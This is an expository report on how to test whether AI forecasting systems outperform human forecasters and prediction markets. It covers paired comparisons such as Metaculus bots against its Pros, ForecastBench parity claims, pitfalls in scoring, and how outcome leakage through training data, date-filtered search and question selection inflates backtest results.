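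New markets may contain more of these errors. According to Wang and colleagues, the earlier study *TimeSeek* found that AI beat the market only shortly after it opened. The House markets were also new, but they were thinly traded too, so their age may not have been what mattered.

### Who is on the other side?

Every dollar that one trader makes in a prediction market comes from another trader, and the exchange takes fees. An AI can therefore make money by being better than the people who accept its offers, even if it is worse than the best traders.

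Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 69% of Polymarket users lose money, and suggest that an AI forecasting at the market's level may already outperform most participants. This is plausible, but people can lose money without forecasting badly. The ordinary traders in Joshua Della Vedova's study often lost because they paid too much.

The people who lose may also have little influence on the price. Crane and Strumpf found that in Kalshi's 2024 election markets, traders with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the money traded and had the highest returns, while people who made a single trade had the lowest. Some of that difference is due to Trump's win, since the frequent traders mostly backed him and the single-trade users mostly backed Harris. An AI that wants to trade large amounts in a busy market has to trade with people who do this constantly, though in a small market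 it may face only casual bettors.

A profit would therefore have to come from liquid markets and many separate bets to show that an AI is better than humans in general. The live pilot reported above meets neither condition very well, and the companies have not published enough to determine whether their results meet them.

### When AI systems help to set the price

Automated traders already earn large sums in these markets, although we can't tell from Della Vedova's data how many of them rely on AI forecasts. As more AI systems compete for these profits, the market price becomes a worse measure of human ability. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and human traders alone would price it at 60 cents. AI systems that estimate 69% buy until the price reaches 69 cents. A new AI that correctly estimates 70% is better than every human and every other AI in the market, but it would gain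 only 1 cent per contract on average, before a fee of about 1.5 cents. Its expected Brier score would be better than the market price's by only 0.0001, compared with 0.01 against the human price.

An AI that fails to beat the market may thus still be much better than people. This might be one reason models did poorly against prices from September 2026, though nobody has tested it. Testing models against older prices would avoid the problem, but a model may have learned the outcomes in training.

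The opposite mistake is possible if AI traders tend to make the same errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets in which ten AI agents traded with each other on 50 questions. The agents tended to be right or wrong together. If their errors had been independent, with each agent wrong 44% of the time, all ten would have been wrong on only about 1 question in 3,700.

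Correlated errors reduce the value of a crowd. By a standard formula, N forecasters whose errors have a correlation of r are worth about N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones, so ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. If similar AI systems came to dominate a market, their shared mistakes could push the price further from the truth than human traders would. An AI that didn't make those mistakes could then beat the price without being better than people.

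### Can researchers keep a human reference?

One remedy is to recruit a panel of people to make forecasts, as ForecastBench did with superforecasters. But panelists might consult a chatbot or look up a market price that AI traders helped to set. Researchers can forbid this, though a ban is hard to enforce when people work from home for several days. Good forecasters also normally use market prices, so hiding them from the panel would give the AI weaker opponents.

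Another option is a closed platform that verifies its users and bans automated accounts. This would stop programs from trading directly, but not people from copying an AI's forecasts. Restrictions can also make a market less accurate. In the study by Crane and Strumpf, PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, had a Brier score of 0.219 on the 2024 presidential race. The four markets without such a cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185. This is again only one outcome, but it fits the concern that small markets attract less effort. An AI might therefore beat a closed market because the market was small, not because its traders were human.

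Researchers can also record human forecasts before the AI publishes its own. This prevents people from copying the AI under test, although they could still use other AIs. The AI must not get extra time, because even a short delay can decide the result. On ForecastBench, ten days of news improved the market's Brier score by about 0.008, slightly more than the largest edge in the simulation. It is fairest for both sides to submit sealed forecasts at the same time.

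Sealed forecasts from a well-paid panel would probably be the best of these options, but panels are expensive and can answer far fewer questions than a market. The effort may be worthwhile for someone who wants to know whether AI has overtaken human judgment, because that requires a human reference. Someone who only wants the most accurate forecast can compare the AI with the market price, whether humans or AIs set it.

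## What do paired comparisons with human forecasters show?

Since 2024, Metaculus has run a contest in which a team of AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions without seeing each other's answers. The professionals won clearly in three of the first four seasons. In both 2026 seasons, the bots came so close that neither side had a clear lead. This is the best evidence so far that AI forecasters are near the level of the best humans, but it doesn't show that they are better, or even equally good.

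### How a paired comparison works

In a paired comparison, both sides answer the same questions by the same deadline. The researcher subtracts one side's score from the other's on each question, then averages the differences. Here is an invented example using squared errors.

| Human forecast | AI forecast | Outcome | Human error | AI error | AI's score edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | Yes | 0.003 | 0.005 | −0.002 |
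| 60% | 65% | Yes | 0.160 | 0.123 | 0.038 |
| 70% | 66% | No | 0.490 | 0.436 | 0.054 |
| 10% | 12% | No | 0.010 | 0.014 | −0.004 |
| **Average** | | | **0.166** | **0.144** | **0.021** |

The human's errors range from 0.003 to 0.490, mostly because some questions were harder than others or had surprising outcomes. The AI answered the same questions, so these effects largely cancel in the last column.

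A paired test therefore needs far fewer questions. If the two sides' errors have a correlation of 0.9, it needs only a tenth as many as a test that gives each side different questions.

### Metaculus's bots against its Pros

Metaculus uses a logarithmic version of this difference, called the head-to-head score:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

The score compares the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome, so a positive score favours the bots. If the bots say 80%, the Pros say 70% and the event happens, the bots score 13. If the event does not happen, the bots gave the actual outcome 20% and the Pros gave it 30%, so the bots score −41.

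The spring 2026 season had 297 scored questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Metaculus also gave a random third of them to the Pros, forecasters it had chosen for their record on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days.

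Metaculus scored the forecasts that were in place when a question closed, so a Pro who answered on the first day and never updated was relying on older news than the bots. The Pros may also have used AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) says that top human forecasters already use it for research and analysis.

Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots using only questions that the Pros did not answer, so that bots that got lucky on the shared questions would not be more likely to make the team. In spring, cassi and jonahSingerbot finished in the top ten across all questions but not on the bot-only ones, so laertes and nostreambot took their places. The two dropped bots were among the top 20 individuals on the shared questions, but their replacements were not.

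The scores for all six seasons are below. The summer interval is an estimate based on the p-values in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
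| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the correct answer about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 49% instead of 60%. A score of −1.25 would correspond to 59.3% instead of 60%.

The first four seasons show no clear trend, and Metaculus notes that the bots' true score could have been about −15 throughout. The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be luck (95% interval roughly 10 to 28 points). The further improvement in summer could easily be luck (p = 0.784).

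The two teams' forecasts also seem to have become more alike. The standard deviation of the head-to-head score across questions fell from about 42 points in Q2 2025 to 18 points in spring 2026. Either better bots or Pros consulting the same AI models as the bots would produce this pattern.

Newer models probably explain part of the improvement. Nine of the ten highest-scoring bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey had used GPT-5.4. The software around the model also seems to matter more than it used to. In Q2 2025, one of Metaculus's own simple bots, which ran a short prompt on OpenAI's o3, came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best simple bot came 18th out of 173.

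The bots did best on questions with numeric answers. In spring they scored 3.5 on these, compared with −2.5 on yes-or-no questions and −5.0 on multiple-choice questions, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Metaculus also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the expected range, so the bots' worst numeric errors didn't lower their score.

### One bot or a team of bots?

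The bot team's result does not apply to a typical bot. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, far worse than the team of the ten best bots. In spring, the top bot scored −4.5 alone, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

The Pros also did better when Metaculus ranked everyone individually. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

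Nine Pros beat every bot even though the two teams were nearly level. One reason is that the ranking uses total points, which penalises bots that skipped questions. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot from the forecasting company Preseen, answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th, but its average score would have put it fifth. Pooling may also have helped the bots more than the Pros, who had already seen each other's forecasts.

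These rankings are less reliable than the team comparison. The best Pro's average score in spring was 25.3 and the best bot's was 20.5, but their 95% intervals overlap. There were also 274 bots and ten Pros, so the bots had many more chances for one of them to get lucky.

### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in 93.5% of such seasons. The p-value is not the probability that the teams are equally good.

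A test that is too small can also fail to detect a real difference. In Q4 2024, the bots scored −8.9, but the difference was not significant because the interval just included zero. This does not show that the bots matched the Pros, especially since the bots lost clearly in the seasons before and after.

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise. It is compatible with a Pro lead of 6 points, which is larger than any lead compatible with the spring result. Metaculus wrote that the spring season "should not be confused with a tie".

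To show that two teams are equal for practical purposes, a researcher has to decide beforehand on the largest gap that would not matter. The whole interval then has to fall within that limit. Suppose the limit were 5 points, roughly the difference between giving the correct answer a probability of 60% rather than 57%. The spring result would just pass and the summer result would fail. With a limit of 3 points, both would fail.

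The average score across the two seasons, weighted by their precision, is about −1, with an interval from −4 to 2, assuming the bots were equally good in both. The best bot team was probably level with the Pros or slightly worse in 2026, and a large lead for either side is unlikely.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament in which humans and AI systems compete as individuals. Each season has about fifty questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. Astral Codex Ten concluded that humans and AIs were in a "statistical dead heat".

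The AI systems did even better in summer. On August 20, while the tournament was still running, the bot laertes led with 661 points. Two humans followed with 621 and 588, and the bots cassi and manticAI were fourth and fifth with 557 and 533. AI systems held five of the top ten places.

These standings are weak evidence about who is better. If the Cup's points use the same logarithmic scale as the head-to-head score, the leader's 40-point margin equals what a forecaster gains by giving 90% instead of 60% to one event that happens. The leader, laertes, also did not reach the top 20 in spring on the questions shared with the Pros. Its maker may have improved it since, but a bot's rank can also change a lot through luck.

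De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls such successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The autumn Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

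None of these systems was significantly less accurate than the superforecasters, although the superforecasters still topped the overall leaderboard. Google DeepMind's system would fall this far behind only 14% of the time if it were as accurate as they were. Cassi's result gives much less reason to suspect a gap.

The institute makes a stronger claim about the questions that software generates from statistics. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these by May, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard by July. The institute says such questions may suit AI because they involve looking up large amounts of data and calculating how often similar events have happened.

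Unlike the Metaculus contest, this comparison was not paired, because the AI systems answered later questions than the superforecasters did. The result therefore depends on ForecastBench's adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. The institute adds that rankings may change as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with AI and superforecasters being equally accurate than with an AI lead.

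### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in their reputation. Its reply to the institute makes several criticisms of varying strength.

Its best argument is that the human baseline dates from July 2024. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would fix this, but no results had appeared by early December. An old baseline doesn't necessarily favour the AI systems, though, because market prices may have been easier to beat in 2024.

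Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. It cites randomised trials in which teams outperformed individuals. This is a fair criticism of the claim that AI has matched superforecasters at their best. But the superforecasters could discuss each other's forecasts, and the AI systems could not update theirs during a round either.

The reply also raises the possibility, discussed earlier, that the top systems aggregate market prices. But the superforecasters saw market prices too.

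Another objection concerns the choice of questions. One of ForecastBench's market questions was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment argues that decision-makers care more about new geopolitical situations with little data. An AI could match superforecasters on questions like the one about Messi without matching them on questions about those situations.

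In Good Judgment's earlier article *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster points out that with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. This is less of a problem if the same system keeps beating the human score on new questions.

Good Judgment also said in its reply that Metaculus's Pros had always beaten the bots "by a large margin". This was true of the results published at the time, but in September Metaculus published the much closer spring result in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

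Alexander (2026) went further than the institute, writing in November in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. The paired results from Metaculus make it plausible that AI forecasters equal top humans, but don't support the claim that they beat them.

Alexander limits the claim to traditional questions because, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. Experts told him that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at these.

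### The Financial Times test on interest rates

The Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The comparison was a backtest, so the newspaper gave the AI only information from before each decision. According to Good Judgment's account, the AI did about as well as the market but no better.

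According to its explanation, the AI "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for the April 2026 decision, so its result is weak evidence of independent judgment, as is the score of a forecaster that copies market prices.

Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. They gave a 100% chance to the rate cut that happened in September 2025, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was below 90% before it rose.

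This is a small advantage on a single event. If the market's forecast was 92%, its squared error was only 0.006. A forecast of 100% is also risky, because its logarithmic score is infinitely bad if it is wrong. The Fed makes about eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test can have covered only about 14, and most of them were probably easy to predict. A test this small can't establish whether superforecasters are better than an AI.

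### Disagreements decide the result

If an AI and a human give almost the same forecast, the outcome reveals almost nothing about which of them is better. For squared errors, the AI's edge on a question is:

score edge = 2 × (AI forecast − human forecast) × (outcome − midpoint)

The midpoint is the average of the two forecasts, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the AI forecasts 70%, the human forecasts 50% and the event happens, the edge is 2 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.16. If the AI forecasts 51% instead, the edge is only about 0.01.

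Small disagreements are also harder to settle. To find out whether 80% is a better forecast than 60%, a researcher can check whether such events happen more than 70% of the time. Choosing between 71% and 69% involves the same check, but each forecast is only 1 percentage point from 70% instead of 10, so it takes about a hundred times as many questions.

A few questions can therefore provide nearly all the evidence. If an AI and a human differ by 2 percentage points on 80 questions and by 20 points on another 20, those 20 account for about 96% of the total squared difference between their forecasts. Researchers should report how many questions had large differences, because a test with hundreds of questions may contain very few of them.

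Agreement can still be useful to know about, because an AI that independently gives the same answers as a team of superforecasters can replace them on such questions at a much lower cost. But both can be wrong, and a paired comparison cannot detect this. In Alexander's example, human and AI superforecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, in 2026, and AI did solve one. If both sides said 5%, their head-to-head score on that question would be zero.

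### How to choose the contested questions

Researchers should decide how far apart the AI and human forecasts must be for a question to count as contested before they know any outcomes. Otherwise, they could try margins of 5, 10 and 15 percentage points and report whichever favours their preferred side. They should also publish the result for all questions, since the AI's average edge on contested questions will usually be further from zero than its overall edge.

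The margin should suit the scoring rule. A gap in percentage points works well with the Brier score, but with a logarithmic score it can miss important disagreements near 0% and 100%. For example, if the Pros say 5%, the bots say 1% and the event happens, the bots' head-to-head score is −161, but a margin of 10 percentage points would leave this question out. A difference in log-odds would be a better margin for logarithmic scores. A difference of 0.5, for example, separates 50% from 62% and 5% from 8%.

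Very large gaps often come from misreading the question rather than from different views about the future. Bot makers told Metaculus that resolution criteria and unusual cases cause catastrophic misses. Suppose the bots misread a deadline and forecast 1%, the Pros forecast 90%, and the event happens. The bots would score −450 on that question, which would lower their average over 99 questions by 4.5 points, more than three times the Pros' lead in spring 2026.

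But a large gap can also mean that one side found something the other missed. De Neufville describes how Preseen's AI read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board, which few human forecasters would do. AI agents can miss evidence that a human would find, because they cannot open some web pages.

Before a question resolves, a reviewer can read both sides' explanations without knowing which came from the AI, and mark the question if one side misunderstood it. Marked questions should stay in the main result, because a forecaster who misreads questions is less useful. A second result without them would show whether the two sides also differ in how well they judge events.

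### Why counting wins misleads

A simpler way to compare forecasters is to count the questions on which each had the better score. By this count, one forecaster can look better than another without having any more information.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated human gives an 80% chance to each of 100 events, and an AI says 81% every time. The AI has the better score whenever the event happens, so it should win about 80 questions and lose 20. If each question were a fair coin toss, 80 or more wins would occur less than once in a billion tries. Yet the AI's average Brier score is 0.0001 worse than the human's, because its score is better by only 0.0039 on each question it wins and worse by 0.0161 on each question it loses.

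The AI can benefit from this without seeing the human's forecasts, as long as it reaches similar conclusions and states them a little more confidently.

The same problem appeared in spring 2026, when the Pros had the better score on 64% of the 99 shared questions. A test based on wins alone would have shown them to be significantly better than the bots, with a p-value of about 0.01. But when the bots won, they tended to win by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly equal, and the usual test on score differences gave a one-sided p-value of 0.247.

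One possible explanation is that the Pros were more confident than the bots. If the Pros forecast 95%, the bots forecast 90% and the true chance is 92%, the Pros score about 5 points higher than the bots on 92% of questions and about 69 points lower on the rest, so the bots come out slightly ahead on average.

Researchers should therefore report the average score difference under a proper scoring rule, with an interval. A single misread question can move that average by several points, so they should also report how much of the average comes from the few largest differences.

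## How can leakage create a false edge?

Comparing an AI with people is fair only if the AI had no information from after the forecast date. Live tests meet this condition because nobody knows the outcomes yet. But many claims about AI forecasters are based on backtests, in which researchers ask the AI about events that have already happened and try to keep later information away from it. A backtest gives a score immediately, without the months of waiting that a live test can require.

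Later information is difficult to keep out because search engines often return pages that reveal the answer, even when researchers ask only for older pages. An AI that reads such pages can seem to beat the market by a wide margin without forecasting anything.

### Why a small leak matters

Suppose an AI and the market both have an average Brier score of 0.20 on 1,000 questions. If the outcomes of 20 questions leak to the AI, so that it scores 0 on those instead of 0.20, its average improves by 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004. This false edge, from a leak on 2% of questions, is slightly larger than GPT-5's lead over the market in the Kalshi comparison (0.003) and about the same as Claude Fable 5's edge in simulated trading (0.0039).

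Asking more questions does not remove the false edge. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out over a long test, but leaks almost always help the AI, so a longer test would only make the edge look more certain.

Leaks matter most on contested questions, where the AI and the market disagree. An AI that has seen the outcome will forecast near 0% or 100%, so it will usually disagree with the market. If 100 of the 1,000 questions are contested and all 20 leaks are among them, a fifth of the contested questions are worthless as evidence. A simulated trader would also bet the most on these leaked questions and win every time.

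### Outcomes in the training data

A language model may have learned the outcome of a forecast question during its training. Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data supposedly ends. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a model may still know about events after that date. The cutoff may cover only the main body of training text, while later training on users' feedback adds newer facts.

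For example, a version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, it answered that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The answer may have been a guess, because newspapers had reported in October that a meeting was likely.

Some researchers tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 Metaculus questions. About 200 had resolved before every model's cutoff, so the models had probably seen the answers. The rest resolved after all the cutoffs. The researchers told the models to use only information from before 2023.

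The models still did much better on the older questions, although they should have done about equally well on both sets if the instruction had worked. The instruction closed 48% of the original gap in Brier score. The remaining gap was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length.

Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably catch leakage. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations did not refer to later events, but the gap was still 0.097.

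To check whether the newer questions were just harder, Li, Wang and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran until about the end of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. The difference of 0.068 is about four times the superforecasters' edge over the market on ForecastBench. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek was slightly worse than GPT-5.1. This is only one pair of models, but neither question difficulty nor general ability explains the result well.

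### Search results from after the cutoff

An AI that can search the web may find an outcome that it never learned in training. Most backtests try to prevent this with a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They used Google's filter to search for pages from before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

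One cause of leakage is that publishers update old pages. For a November 2021 question on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database that went online in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Page dates can also be wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal answers. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 mentioned no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

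The researchers then gave pages on 93 questions to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. With leak-free pages, it had a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than always answering 50%. With only the pages that contained major leaks, it scored 0.108. A typical backtest would show a smaller effect, because the researchers chose questions with at least one page that revealed the answer and removed the clean pages that would normally appear alongside it.

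Tao and colleagues ran an experiment closer to an ordinary backtest. After 60 of their questions had settled, they repeated their original searches with date filters and asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to forecast from the old and the new results.

| Search results | Questions whose answer the results all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded while questions were open | 10% | 0.224 |
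| Serper, date-filtered afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, date-filtered afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, date-filtered afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |

(The 10% in the first row consists mostly of false alarms and of facts that were already public.)

The market had a Brier score of 0.176 on the full set of 144 questions, from which the researchers drew these 60. With Exa's filtered results, a model that trailed the market on live evidence would have seemed to beat it by almost 0.10. Exa's filter removed pages with a later date but let through undated pages, which made up 61% of the results.

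Researchers can make leaks much rarer. Alur and colleagues blocked several sites that often leaked, and estimated that 1.65% of the AIA Forecaster's search results still contained later information. They used an AI judge to flag suspicious responses, and checked 502 responses by hand. Removing everything the judge flagged changed the system's Brier score on ForecastBench only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

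This is reassuring, but the true rate may be higher. The judge missed 9 leaks among the 421 hand-checked responses that it had passed. If those responses were typical, about 3% of all search results leaked, and removing the flagged ones would have left most of these leaks in place.

Even a low leakage rate per search can affect many questions, because a forecaster runs many searches for each one. When Alur and colleagues ran their system with gpt-oss-120b, 17% of its searches leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. The system's Brier score was 0.108, compared with the market's 0.111, making gpt-oss-120b the only one of seven models to beat the market. The researchers called this result a "mirage" and excluded it.

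Even unedited pages can leak the outcome of an event through their position in the search results, because search engines rank old pages using current information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan", limiting the results to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. The writer Gwern Branwen gave another example in a comment on the forum post *AI forecasting bots incoming*. If Israel attacks Iran, older articles that predicted an attack will rise in the rankings, while articles that argued the opposite will sink or disappear. An AI that reads the top results will then lean towards the right answer, even though every article is authentic and correctly dated.

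### New headlines and prices beside old articles

A web page usually contains more than its article, and the other material can be newer. When El Lahib and colleagues searched for North Korean missile launches, they found a 2016 article whose text didn't mention later events. But a box of related stories next to it mentioned a launch in December 2023, which answered the forecasting question.

Live price displays cause the same problem. Alur and colleagues asked a search service for information about shares in Tapestry, a US fashion company, from before July 21, 2024. The service returned a price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a financial site. That price would greatly help anyone forecasting the share price as of July 2024.

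Checking the article's publication date does not catch these leaks, because the date is correct. Wang and colleagues therefore had an AI reviewer remove recommendation lists and live displays from each page before judging the article. They also discarded the titles and summaries that the search engine generates afresh, because these can mention later events.

### Questions that give away their answers

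The choice of questions can leak outcomes even if the AI has no access to later text. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a backtest in 2025 includes this among its resolved questions, the answer must be No, because the question could not have resolved Yes before 2026.

More often, the clue points to Yes. If a question about whether a civil war will begin before 2036 has resolved by 2024, the war must have begun. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of questions in one well-known test had resolved early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial to answer for someone who knew when they had resolved.

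An AI that scored 0 instead of 0.20 on all of those questions would improve its average score by about 0.008 in the first test and 0.02 in the second. People who made forecasts while the questions were open could not use this clue. An AI can use it if it detects that it is being backtested, or if its developers trained it on questions with the same pattern.

To avoid this problem, researchers should include a question only if every possible answer could have been settled by the time of the test. The question about the Queen fails this rule, as does any question whose deadline has not passed.

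Questions that researchers write from news articles after the event also tend to contain details that give away the answer, because the articles mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even simple classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the same set.

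Wang and colleagues describe similar problems elsewhere. In one collection, over 40% of the selected questions contained the text of the answer until its creators edited them. *Hindcast* (2026), another backtest, kept only Polymarket questions on which earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. This makes forecasting from Reddit look easier than it is. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that AI agents that could see the outcomes wrote some of the questions in their own test.

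### The "539" episode

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. The bot searched for news articles and used GPT-4o to turn them into a probability. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested it on 177 past Metaculus questions. The bot was on the correct side of 50% on 87.7% of them and the human crowd on 87.0%, a lead of about one question.

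The researchers assumed that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and they limited searches to articles from before a set date. Neither safeguard is reliable, for the reasons described above.

Danny Halawi, who had helped build an earlier AI forecaster, ran the bot's code on 324 other questions that had all opened after November 2023. The bot had a Brier score of 0.195, much worse than the crowd's 0.141. Halawi also found that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, the subject of one of the Metaculus questions.

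It is unclear how much leakage contributed to the original result. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, published the same month, lists contaminated data as one problem. Another is that the researchers rescaled only the bot's forecasts, as described earlier. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts and acknowledges a conflict of interest. Halawi's replication was informal, but the crowd answered the same new questions, so the difficulty of the questions alone cannot explain why the bot fell so far behind the crowd.

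### When is a market price a leak?

A market price is a leak if it dates from after the forecast. If a backtest uses a forecast date of July 1, that day's price is fair to use because it was public at the time, but the July 20 price is a leak because it reflects almost three weeks of later news. Once the event has happened, the price is close to $0 or $1, which practically reveals the outcome.

Copying the July 1 price is a separate problem from leakage. Paleka and colleagues propose measuring an AI's edge over the human crowd. Researchers who do this can openly give the AI the price from the forecast date, but a later price would make that edge meaningless.

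Blocking prediction-market sites stops the AI from copying market prices and, in a backtest, from reading the result on a settled market's page. If researchers want the AI to have the price, they can supply a saved one with its date and time.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Live questions with timestamped forecasts | Nothing, if the outcome is still unknown when the AI answers | Months of waiting, and new questions for every new model |
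| A frozen archive of old pages or search results | Outcomes from training, and clues in the choice of questions | The AI can read only what someone saved |
| A model with an early training cutoff | Search results, and clues in the choice of questions | The newest models can't take part |
| An audit of what the AI read | Anything the auditor misses, and outcomes from training | Labour, and the loss of some legitimate pages |

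Live tests are the most reliable. The Metaculus contest between bots and Pros and ForecastBench's regular rounds are both live, so leaked outcomes cannot explain how close AI systems came to the best humans there. But live tests are slow. Alur and colleagues supplemented their backtests with a week of live forecasts in August 2025, and only 64 markets had closed by the time they checked the results. The AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.100 and the market 0.111, a difference that could easily be luck.

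Frozen archives let researchers test many systems on the same evidence. Researchers can build one by saving search results while the questions are open, as Tao and colleagues did. This preserves the original ranking as well as the pages. But forecasters can only use searches that someone ran at the time, and researchers have to start collecting before they know the outcomes.

Wang and colleagues instead used a general archive of about 20 million news pages and old versions of Wikipedia articles. The archive can support questions written long afterwards, and their search tool ranks pages using only the archive. It lacks many company, regulator and industry pages, so they added a web search in which an AI reviewer screened every page and withheld 16% of them. This cost about $1,200 in total.

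Comparing results from the screened search and the archive gives a rough limit on how much the search could have leaked. No model did more than 1.5 points better on the Brier Index with screened search than with the archive, which cannot contain later pages. Kimi K3 had the largest difference, equal to about 0.012 in Brier score. Better sources may explain much or all of that difference, but a leak even a third as large would matter in a comparison with the market.

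An early training cutoff keeps a model from learning the outcomes in training, which archives can't do. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only questions that opened after the model's release. Either rule excludes most past questions for the newest models, which are the ones people most want to test. Wang and colleagues tested several models released after the date of the forecasts, and argued that the models did not know the outcomes because they did poorly without search. That check would detect a model that knew many of the outcomes, but could miss one that knew only 2% of them.

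Audits and filters can also distort a test. Suppose an article predicted that a merger would fail, and its publisher rewrote it after the merger succeeded. A filter correctly removes the new version, but a forecaster at the time would have read the mistaken prediction. Paleka and colleagues point out that removing such articles makes the AI look better than it is.

Filters that remove too much can instead understate an AI's skill. Afifi and colleagues published a record of an AI researching whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. The filter rejected the first two pages the AI tried to open. At its fifth step, the AI was still looking for Trump's positions from the 2024 election campaign.

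Backtests are still useful for developing an AI forecaster because they quickly show whether a change seems to help. But the version with the best score may just be the best at finding leaks, as happened with gpt-oss-120b. Developers who want to claim that their system beats humans should therefore confirm the result with live forecasts.

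## How many questions and how much time does a verdict need?

The number of questions needed depends mainly on how much better the AI is than the humans. A large lead could show up in a single season of a forecasting contest, but detecting a small lead could take thousands of questions. The time needed depends on when the questions resolve, which can be decades away.

### How much better than humans could an AI be?

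Many events are partly random, so even an ideal forecaster could not predict them with certainty. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think people are already close to this limit. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They acknowledge that this prediction is imprecise, because it is unclear how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

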